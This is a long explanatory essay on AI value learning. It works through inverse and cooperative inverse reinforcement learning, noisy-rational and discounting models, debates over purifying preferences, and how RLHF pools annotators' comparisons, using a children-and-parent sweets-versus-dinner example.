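# Learning values from people with unequal authority or foresight

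## Learning values from many people's choices, and the case of the child and the parent

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices, instead of starting with a fixed goal. Daniel Dewey suggested this approach in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*, according to *Value Learning*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The system considers many possible sets of values and gives the likelier ones more weight when choosing what to do.

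Such a system learns different values depending on whom it watches. A reader of the same forum imagined an AI that learns from children and concludes that sweets are better than a proper dinner and video games are better than homework. Learning from parents as well, and giving them more influence, might correct the mistake. But the reader saw the same problem with humanity as a whole. People raise the global temperature and drive species to extinction, and the reader suggested that an AI watching them would conclude that they want this.

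The reader, who admitted not having done the mathematics, was commenting on a post about a technique called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* page lists the post as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning vs. Irrational Human Preferences*, by the user orthonormal, dated 18 June 2016. The post grew out of workshops at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had hosted over the preceding three weeks.

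### From choices to values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to infer a person's values from their behaviour. It represents those values as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and looks for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. IRL needs an assumption about how the person plans, because the same act can reflect quite different values depending on what the person foresaw.

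The simplest assumption is that people plan perfectly. Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning people's biases together with their rewards, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020) that when he started on the subject, the available techniques all assumed that humans act optimally. He called this assumption clearly false.

In a milder version, the noisy-rational model, people pick the better option most of the time and err at random, less often when more is at stake. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) make the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × value), where β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always picking the best option. When β is 1, an option worth one unit more than its only rival is chosen about 73% of the time, and an option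 worth three units more is chosen about 95% of the time.

The models also use a discount factor to compare values across time. This is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a benefit once for each period of delay. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values ten units of benefit one period away as much as nine units now, while someone with a factor of 0.2 values them as much as two units now.

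Noise and short sight both make behaviour a worse guide to values. Random errors go in both directions, and a learner with a good model of them can correct for them given enough observations. Short sight, which means giving later effects less weight in a choice than one would on reflection, instead pushes every choice in the same direction. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination among human failings that do not easily fit the formula "true preferences + noise". A child's preference for sweets over dinner looks like another case, at least if the child would later change their mind.

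### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises two problems with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should want them to get what they want rather than want coffee itself. The second problem is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if alone, but someone who hopes to get help from a robot would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

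Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching what the human does. Both players get more reward when the robot knows more about the function, so the human has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn.

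An example from the paper shows how a human can do better by teaching the robot. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human values them almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour in isolation is in general not the best behaviour in such a game.

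The original solution needs two rational players who can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Fisac and colleagues relaxed this requirement by modelling the human as noisily rational. In their simulated kitchen, the robot at first believes that the human wants salad when she wants soup, and she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot running standard IRL cannot infer the recipe from this, but a robot that expects her actions to be informative infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and β at 5, the cooperative pair made the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% under standard IRL. At β = 1, which makes the human's choices much noisier, both methods usually failed, with success rates of 29% and 24%.

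This is real progress on one kind of human imperfection, but the human in that kitchen makes only random errors. She does not choose the salad because the soup will take longer. The game also has only one human and one discount factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as a possible extension.

The forum post accepts that CIRL can cope with noise and slight biases, but objects to how it handles larger departures from ideal behaviour. A CIRL learner interprets a person's behaviour as the optimal strategy for their true reward function, even when its own model of the world predicts that the person will not behave optimally. In one of the post's examples, a person wants to solve a puzzle but cannot do it without a hint. The AI's model of the world includes this limitation, but CIRL still requires the AI to interpret the person's actions as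 those of someone who could have solved the puzzle. When the person gives up, the AI therefore infers that they did not want the solution, and it never offers a hint if doing so has any downside.

In another example, a builder produces a flawless house 80% of the time but can hide flaws every time. An ideal player would reject a flawed house, but real people approve it because they cannot see the flaws. The AI gradually infers that people enjoy being manipulated.

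The puzzle is the closer parallel to the child at the table. In both cases, the person lacks something needed to choose well (a hint for the puzzle, foresight for the child), and the learner mistakes that lack for a preference. CIRL also fits the child's case poorly. In a forum discussion titled *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, one participant notes that CIRL, unlike IRL, assumes the human knows their own utility function and is trying to act on it together with the AI, which a child who grabs a sweet is hardly doing.

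CIRL's shared reward does not require the designer to assume an optimal human, as the noisy-rational version shows, and the designer could in principle model a short-sighted human too. The difficulty is knowing which model to use. When a forum user asked in June 2022 *Is CIRL a promising agenda?*, one respondent, who likes the approach, answered that it relies on a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what an observer can see, and that nobody has one. Using the wrong model of how people choose is called misspecification, and it is as much a problem for plain IRL as for CIRL.

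### The sweets and the dinner in numbers

*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) recommends using toy models of human psychology because they can reveal that a method that works on an idealized rational person would robustly fail on a more realistic one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sweets are worth 3 now and nothing later, while dinner is worth 1 now and 4 one period later. These values hold for everyone, and everyone would agree on reflection that the later benefit matters. Children and parents differ only in how much weight they give that benefit when they choose. Children have a discount factor of 0.2, and parents have one of 0.9. Everyone chooses between the two options noisy-rationally with a coefficient of 1, so the chance of choosing dinner is 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D is the person's discounted value for dinner minus their discounted value for sweets.

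| | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Dinner, as seen when choosing | 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
| Sweets | 3 | 3 |
| Difference D | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Chance of choosing dinner | 23% | 83% |

If there are nine children for every parent, and each person chooses for themselves and equally often, dinners make up about 29% of all choices (0.9 × 0.2315 + 0.1 × 0.8320 = 0.2915).

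A learner observes this share. It already knows that sweets are worth 3 and that dinner is worth 1 now, and it wants to find dinner's later benefit, b. It has the right coefficient but assumes that everybody has a discount factor of 0.9. Under that assumption D equals 1 + 0.9b − 3. The noisy-rational formula also ties D to the observed share: D is the natural logarithm of the odds of dinner, ln(0.2915 / 0.7085), which comes to −0.888. So

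1 + 0.9b − 3 = −0.888, which gives 0.9b = 1.112 and b ≈ 1.24.

The true figure is 4. The learner then values dinner at 1 + 0.9 × 1.24, or about 2.1, and sweets at 3, so it serves sweets. It would still serve sweets if it counted the later benefit in full, since 1 + 1.24 is less than 3.

More data make the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. With 10,000 observed choices, the standard error is about 0.02, and the true value is more than a hundred standard errors from the estimate.

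*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) describes a robot that infers the reward poorly because it wrongly takes a person's demonstrations to be rational, and a robot that does better by learning the rationality coefficient. Changing the coefficient would not help here. With a coefficient of 2, the learner would estimate the later benefit at 1.73; with 0.5, it would estimate 0.25. Dinner beats sweets only if the benefit exceeds 2.22, and no positive coefficient gets the estimate that high, because in a noisy-rational model the option that people choose less often must be the one they value less. As long as the learner assumes that everyone has the same foresight, it does what the majority at this table does.

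The forum post's concession about slight biases holds up. If the children had a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.2, the same learner would estimate the later benefit at about 3.2, which is too low, but it would still serve dinner. The decision changes only when the children's factor drops below about 0.46. A moderately wrong model of people can therefore be good enough for one decision, though the threshold may be different for another menu.

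All this counts as an error only because the example assumes the children are short-sighted. They might instead have a present preference, caring less about later effects even on reflection. The learner would still misjudge the size of the later benefit, but sweets would be the right thing to serve to nine people in ten. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot distinguish short-sightedness from a present preference by observing behavior alone.

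### Unequal foresight and unequal authority

The reader's remedy was to learn from the parents. Parents usually look further ahead than children, and they also have authority, which is the power to decide for others or to limit what others can choose. The reader did not say which of these differences is the reason to learn from parents.

A choice reveals different things depending on the chooser's foresight, but unequal authority also affects whose choices a learner sees. In the calculation above, all ten people chose for themselves. If the parent decides for the whole table, all ten plates follow the parent's choice, and dinner appears 83% of the time. The same learner, with the same false assumption that children have a discount factor of 0.9, now recovers the correct benefit of 4, but only because the parent happens to fit that assumption.

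The learner is less lucky when the person with authority is short-sighted. In a group of nine people with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.2, if they all choose for themselves, dinner makes up 77% of choices and the learner estimates the later benefit at about 3.6. If the short-sighted person decides for everyone, as a manager who cares only about this quarter might, the share of dinners falls to 23% and the estimate to 0.89, because the data no longer reflect the other nine people's preferences.

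Authority over which options are offered can mislead a learner even when people choose freely among them. The forum post gives an example of a person with circular preferences, who picks A over B, B over C and C over A when offered two at a time. Offered all three, this person picks C half the time, more often than either A or B. An AI that shows only B and C, because showing all three carries a slightly higher penalty, sees the person pick B and becomes confident that B is more valuable than C. A parent who decides what is in the cupboard similarly limits what the child's choices can show.

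Parents who show foresight in feeding a child do not always show it in feeding themselves. *The Parents Plate Problem* (American Marketing Association, 2025) describes research that combined interviews, a field experiment at a nursery school and laboratory experiments. Parents who chose healthy food for their children often chose unhealthy food for themselves when the two could share. The researchers attribute this to a tension between worrying whether the child will eat enough now and worrying whether the child is learning healthy habits for the future, and not simply to parents rewarding themselves. A learner that inferred parents' values from what they serve their children would reach different conclusions from one that relied on what they eat themselves. The second learner might be wrong even about the parents' values for their own diet, if they chose chips in case the child refused the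 vegetables.

Learning what humanity wants for the planet is harder than learning what a family wants, because humanity has no equivalent of the parent. Some people look further ahead, but they aren't necessarily the ones who decide, and the people who will live with most of the warming aren't yet making choices that anyone could observe. Unlike the child's choice of sweets, choices that warm the planet also need not be short-sighted. Someone who drives to work may clearly foresee the effect on the climate and also know that staying at home would change it by almost nothing. A billion such decisions can warm the planet without anyone being short-sighted or wanting the result. An AI that concluded that these people want a warmer planet would have misunderstood the situation they were in, and using the correct discount factor for each person would not fix that mistake.

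There are four views on what a learner should do when 29% of the choices it sees are dinners. The first is to count everyone's choices equally, because each person has standing, a claim to count in the decision whether or not they judge well, and a designer who departs from this biases the result. The second is to model each person's foresight, so that the learner infers something about a child's discount factor from the child's choice of sweets, and much less about the worth of dinner. The third, which is closer to the reader's own suggestion, is to give some people's choices more weight in the fit because they look further ahead or answer for others. The fourth is that behaviour is the wrong evidence, and that a machine should learn from people's considered judgement, meaning what they would endorse after thinking it over.

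## The view that everyone's choices should count alike

Nine of the ten people at the table lean towards sweets, and the simplest thing a learner can do is take that preference at face value. On this view, a learner that serves sweets has understood what the group wants, even if it has misjudged how the meal will affect people later.

Many welfare economists similarly defer to people's own views of what is good for them. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives several possible reasons. What is good for a person may simply depend on what that person wants, or the person's own view may be the best evidence available. The second reason is weaker if people often choose badly. Economists can also defer out of respect for people's autonomy, or to stay neutral between different ideas of a good life, and these reasons hold even for someone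 who is mistaken about her own good. Elections work in much the same way. A voter who has not read any party's manifesto still has one vote, because the right to vote depends on membership of the community rather than good judgement.

It also matters who judges which choices are short-sighted. Calling a choice short-sighted means claiming that the chooser would reject it on reflection, so whoever makes that judgment can overrule people while claiming to respect them. If Mindermann and Armstrong are right that behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes, the judgment will depend on the designer's own assumptions.

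### The argument against purifying preferences

The economist Robert Sugden has developed this worry furthest. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a common method in behavioural welfare economics, the field that tries to measure people's welfare while accepting that they often choose inconsistently. Economists who use the method treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification.

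One of their examples is close to value learning. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks contradict one another. Three other economists, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, had proposed fitting the answers with a psychological model that includes the patient's apparent distortions of probability, then replacing the distorted values with undistorted ones before choosing a treatment. A learner that estimated a child's discount factor at 0.2 and then acted as if it were 0.9 would do something very similar.

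An inconsistency between choices does not show which one was wrong. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Hunger today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so one of the choices seems to be a mistake, but it could be either the apple or the Mars bar.

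A purifier might answer that a perfect reasoner would know which option is better. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the published information in the world. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and his own values determine which is better, he will choose it wherever it stands. But they may not, and then he can follow his inclination towards the nearer dish, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the economist to recover.

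Purification therefore seems to assume what Infante and colleagues call an inner rational agent, who has complete and consistent preferences but is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological basis for such an agent. In their view, the popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't provide that basis, because the slow system probably evolved as an addition to the fast one and may be unable to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

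Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. People who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff are presumably making one, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But when a parent limits a two-year-old's chocolate, they write, the child's wish for it "is not a mistake", since it is a real desire for something pleasant and fits every reason the child can understand. The parent is overruling the child for the child's own good. Infante and colleagues object to describing such an act as giving people what they really wanted. They do not say that the act itself is wrong, and they set aside the question of how paternalistic governments should be.

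This argument works well against corrections to preferences that shift with the layout of a counter, where nothing deeper settles what the person wants. It is weaker in the sweets example, because the children would later endorse dinner. That endorsement can be explained without an inner agent, since it comes from the same child some years on, but the learner has to act before then.

Infante and colleagues also allow a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor or an economist may fit a simple model to inconsistent choices to reach a decision, as long as nobody claims that the person already had the preferences in the model. A designer could treat a learned reward function the same way.

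Sugden proposes an opportunity criterion instead of ranking outcomes for people. As Thoma describes it, people are better off when they gain options without losing any, so a table with both sweets and dinner is better than a table with either alone. The criterion cannot compare a table that has only sweets with one that has only dinner, which is the choice the learner faces.

### The reply from behavioural welfare economics

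Thoma agrees with much of this but thinks that one approach can still be defended. She argues that the purifier faces a dilemma. If the purified preferences are meant to be actual states of mind, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set of them. If they are only what the person would want under better conditions, they may be poor evidence of what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read or learn, but that is no reason to take books away from someone who still has things to learn.

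She suggests avoiding this problem by starting from what people actually care about and correcting only the steps that go wrong by their own standards. She defends a cautious way of doing this, proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. Their method first discards clearly mistaken choices, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. Among the remaining choices, it ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. So it doesn't rank chocolate against bananas for a customer whose choice between them depends on where each is placed.

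This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, because the method can leave gaps where Joe has no preference. But it gives a designer little guidance. The child in the earlier calculation picks dinner 23% of the time, so the rule, taken literally, leaves sweets and dinner unranked. A child who always picked sweets would get sweets, unless someone could show that the child was misinformed. And a child who knows they will be hungry at bedtime, but gives it little weight, has not made the vegetarian's kind of mistake.

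Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out limitations of the opportunity criterion. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is meant to avoid any inner agent. On the other side, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *On the Econ within* (2016) concedes that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of its main targets, does not fully endorse the approach it attacks. Sugden, replying to a symposium on his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, still maintains that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent.

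### Witnesses and voters

Much of the disagreement about whether everyone's choices should count equally comes from ambiguity about what those choices are for. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who supply this feedback.

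In the extension model, annotators try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022 largely followed this model, and its researchers preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, such as whether an answer is accurate. In the authority model, annotators have some right to settle how the system behaves because they represent the wider population. Coyne distinguishes the evidence model from the authority model by whether an answer counts because of "what" the annotator says or "who" the annotator is.

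Coyne uses "authority" to mean only the ability to give others reasons to act even when they disagree, in reply to an anticipated objection that authority is a matter for parents and legal systems. Authority in this sense is close to standing and has little to do with a parent's power over what a child eats.

If annotators are witnesses to a fact, a designer can reasonably prefer experts, give reliable people more weight and leave out those who are usually wrong. If they are voters, the designer should select them at random or to represent the population, and should not remove people for disagreeing with one another. Excluding a child for choosing sweets would then be like excluding a voter for backing the wrong party. Coyne also recommends a representative sample when annotators' answers are used as evidence of what a community believes or prefers, as in a poll, even though nobody in the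 sample has any authority.

The learner in the sweets example mixed up these roles. It treated nine children's choices as evidence of dinner's later benefit, which the children barely considered. Someone who believes in equal standing can object to that as strongly as anyone. They could ask a nutritionist how beneficial dinner is and still give all ten people an equal vote on what to eat. Equal counting is much easier to defend as a way to decide what to eat than as a way to find out how nourishing dinner is.

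Under the authority model, designers must also do more than count annotators equally. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority. A group acquires it by being representative, and probably only if the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Giving a few hundred hired annotators equal votes would not give an equal vote to the people who will live with the system.

### Pooled training gives more weight to prolific people

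It would be natural to think that a system trained on everyone's comparisons, without any special weights, counts everyone alike. It generally counts comparisons alike. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for fitting a reward. The learner looks for the reward function r that maximises

(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where n is the number of comparisons and σ is the noisy-rational formula used earlier, with a coefficient of 1. The sum runs over comparisons, and nothing in it records who made them. Somebody who supplies a hundred comparisons appears in the sum a hundred times.

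The effect can reverse a decision even when nobody changes their mind and nobody decides that parents should count for more. Suppose the nine children and one parent have the same chances of choosing dinner as before (23% for each child and 83% for the parent), and each child makes ten comparisons between dinner and sweets. If the parent also makes ten, dinner is again expected to win 29% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours sweets. If the parent makes 73, dinner is expected to win just over half of the 163 comparisons, and the reward favours dinner.

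A child who answers many more comparisons than anyone else can have the same effect. With nine parents who make ten comparisons each and one child who makes 112, the fitted reward favours sweets, even though nine of the ten people lean the other way. People who have more time to answer, or are paid to, get more influence, and there is no reason to expect them to be the ones with foresight.

Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, gives a group's implicit weight as its share of the data, n_A / (n_A + n_B). Its main example is an imagined assistant for academic peer reviewers. Senior researchers write more reviews, so the assistant learns their style and helps them most. They then use it more and supply more data. The chapter's figures for this loop are illustrative, not measured, but the mechanism is plausible.

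A designer can correct for some people giving more comparisons than others by averaging each person's comparisons first and then averaging across people. In the case with the prolific parent, this brings the expected share of dinners back down to 29%. It also raises the standard error of the share from about 3 percentage points to about 4, because each child's ten answers now count as much as the parent's 73. A designer who wants to count people equally therefore has to weight their comparisons, though for a different purpose from schemes that deliberately favour some people's judgement.

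### Why one pooled reward behaves like a Borda count

If everyone contributes the same number of comparisons, the pooled reward treats people alike. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled reward ranks options by their Borda count. In elections, a Borda count gives a candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, it is the average probability that an option wins a comparison against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a learner free to give each option any score.

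If the fitted scores underestimate how often an option wins, on average over its rivals, the learner can improve the fit by raising that option's score. It stops when the predicted and observed averages match. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their average win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which ensures a single solution without changing the order.

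Now suppose the table has six children and four parents, and the menu also includes cold porridge. The children all rank sweets first, dinner second and porridge last. The parents all rank dinner first, porridge second and sweets last. Everyone chooses according to their ranking without error, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Wins against sweets | Wins against dinner | Wins against porridge | Average |
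|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Dinner | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Porridge | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sweets beat each other option by six votes to four, but dinner gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to porridge. If the designer had left porridge out, sweets would have won. Although everyone at this table has equal influence, the outcome still depends on which options the designer chose to compare.

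The children can also get their way by lying. If they claim to prefer porridge to dinner, dinner's average falls to 40% and porridge's rises to 50%, which leaves sweets highest at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have this kind of incentive to misreport.

A Borda count is also a poor measure of how much people care. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students who are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may lose information they need to afford college. Averaging how much each student gains or loses would favour mentioning the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average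 from comparisons alone, however many it has. If people's differences from the average behave like random noise that is the same for every option, the pooled reward gets the order right under mild conditions. The Pell Grant example does not meet that condition. Neither does the choice between sweets and dinner, because a child's short sight lowers the apparent value of dinner but not of sweets.

### The objection from children

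Almost nobody thinks nine children should be able to outvote a parent on every meal. If equal standing requires this, that seems like a good reason to reject equal standing, at least as a rule for interpreting choices.

A defender might limit the rule to adults. Most societies do this with votes, and a fixed age is harder to abuse than a test of foresight. But the obvious reason for excluding children is that they judge badly, and some adults do too, so the defender has to explain why bad judgement disqualifies children but not adults. The defender could reasonably reply that a test for adults would give too much power to whoever sets it, but this reply rests on distrust of the testers and doesn't show that judgement is irrelevant.

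The remark about the two-year-old's chocolate suggests a better reply, which is to separate what the child wants from who decides. The learner records truthfully that the child wants sweets, and a separate, openly stated rule gives the parent the final say over dinner. The parent then cannot pass off a decision as the child's preference, and the child's wish stays on record and can still count for something, perhaps at the weekend. This seems to be the view's strongest position. But counting choices alike is then not enough to decide what to serve, and the designer still has to work out who needs a guardian and for which decisions.

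The parent could also cast the children's votes for them. Everyone still counts once, but the parent's judgement decides all ten votes, which in practice is hard to distinguish from giving the parent ten times the weight.

Choices that affect other people are easier to handle. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Stanford's chapter separates preferences about one's own life from preferences about what others do. It suggests that a system may have grounds to override preferences that harm third parties, that formed under poor conditions such as fatigue, or that add up to collective harm. Someone can therefore believe everyone's choice of food deserves equal respect and still deny that drivers' choices settle how warm the planet should get.

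The future people who will live with most of that warming also have standing, but a learner that counts every observed choice equally leaves them out, as it does newborn babies. Including them would require someone to speak for them, and the principle of counting choices alike does not determine who that should be.

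## The view that each person's foresight should be modelled

The children and the parent may want the same things and differ only in how far ahead they look. If so, a learner can estimate each person's values and foresight, then act only on the values. Like equal counting, this approach gives nobody's choices extra weight, but it accounts for each person's foresight when inferring values from those choices.

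Take the earlier numbers again. The learner knows that sweets are worth 3 and that dinner is worth 1 now, but it no longer assumes a discount factor for anyone. It does assume that dinner brings everybody the same later benefit, b. The children choose dinner 23% of the time, and under the noisy-rational formula this means that the later benefit looks worth 0.8 to them when they choose. The parent's 83% corresponds to 3.6. So

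child's discount factor × b = 0.8

parent's discount factor × b = 3.6

The two equations have three unknowns, so they don't have a unique solution. The true values fit (a benefit of 4, with factors of 0.2 and 0.9), but so does a benefit of 8 with factors of 0.1 and 0.45. The learner can still infer that the parent's factor is four and a half times the child's. If no factor is above 1, the benefit must also be at least 3.6. Dinner is then worth at least 4.6 in total, against 3 for sweets, so a learner that counts the later benefit in full serves dinner.

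To find b itself, the learner would have to see the same benefit at more than one delay. If a child values it at 0.8 when it is one period away and at 0.16 when two periods away, the child's factor is 0.2 and the benefit is 4.

The learner can model each person's foresight only if it knows who made each choice. A group of equally short-sighted people could also produce the pooled share of 29%. The standard RLHF formula leaves out the identity of the person making each choice.

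Someone also has to decide how much the learner should discount delayed benefits when it acts. With a benefit of 4, dinner beats sweets only if the discount factor is above 0.5. A learner that estimated everything correctly but planned with the child's own factor of 0.2 would serve sweets again. Keeping only the values therefore requires judging that the child's impatience is not one of them.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

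*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to estimate values and foresight together. It was motivated by cases like that of a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise may predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong.

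Their model uses hyperbolic discounting instead of a constant discount factor. In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a benefit d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts like this prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 shrinks to $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. This never happens with a constant discount factor, because one extra day always shrinks a benefit by the same proportion.

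People who discount hyperbolically may or may not foresee that their preferences will change. A naive discounter assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a sophisticated discounter predicts the change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people walking to lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop. Near the shop, the doughnuts are almost immediate while the café's benefits are still some way off, so she gives in. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

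The model gives each restaurant an immediate value and a delayed one. It then infers which combinations of values, beliefs, noise and discounting could have produced the route. Alice's route makes little sense for someone who simply prefers doughnuts, because she passed up a closer doughnut shop at the start. So either she is very erratic, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past them.

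Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go efficiently to the café on two outings, which gave them some idea of what the walker liked. They then saw Alice's or Beth's route, and rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another experiment, 31 people saw Alice's route and 40 saw Beth's without knowing anything about the walker. Their ratings and the model's inferences both favoured explanations other than short sight, such as a false belief about which places were open.

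The last experiment is closest to the problem of the sweets. Fifty people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two outings and the café, reached by Beth's long route, on one. Of these, 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café, and the model gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. A model that did not allow for changes of mind would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement is encouraging, but the 95% interval around the 54% runs from 47% to 61%, so the experiment does not show that most people would reason this way. It also does not show that the inference is right, since the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses about other people's preferences.

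### What short-sighted choices reveal

In a simulation, researchers set a person's values in advance, so they can check whether a learner infers them correctly. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases, let a learner watch them, and measured how much probability the learner ended up giving to their true reward function. They modelled short-sightedness in three ways: a low discount factor, a planning horizon of only a few steps, and hyperbolic discounting.

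In some cases, a learner that assumed noisy rationality would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. One example is a small grid with a reward near the bottom and another near the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead cannot take the top reward into account, so they go to the bottom one. The learner assumes they compared both, and concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. It therefore rules out many reward functions that it considered possible before watching, possibly including the true one.

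More surprisingly, a learner that had an exact model of a person's bias often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues show why with a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. The driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner can infer almost nothing from watching. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally if speed matters little but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot.

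| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained about the reward | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 1.383 |

A learner starts with an uncertainty of about 1.386, the natural logarithm of four. Watching the driver with the shortest horizon halves that uncertainty.

Part of this advantage comes from the comparison with a chooser who never errs. Such a person always takes the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, so an observer can't tell from the choice how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that random noise can also make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, because when people err less often at higher stakes, their error rate indicates how much is at stake.

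The advantage also depends on what the learner wants to know. In the dinner example, short-sighted children give little weight to dinner's later benefit, so their choices reveal little about it. If the learner knows everyone's discount factor, the information one choice gives about that benefit is γ² × p × (1 − p), where γ is the chooser's discount factor and p is their chance of choosing dinner. This is about 0.113 for the parent and 0.007 for a child. The parent's choice is therefore about sixteen times as informative as a child's, and more informative than the nine children's choices combined, counting one choice per child. A learner with the correct model would rely mostly on the parent for this estimate, even though the designer never gave parents a higher weight.

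A learner rarely has exactly the right model, but Chan and colleagues found that a roughly right one often helps. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true even of a learner that confused two types of short-sightedness, for example by assuming a low discount factor when the person had a short planning horizon. But the learner needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

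### Learning the bias from data

A designer who does not know how people plan might try to learn this along with their values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns values into actions, then searched for the values that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

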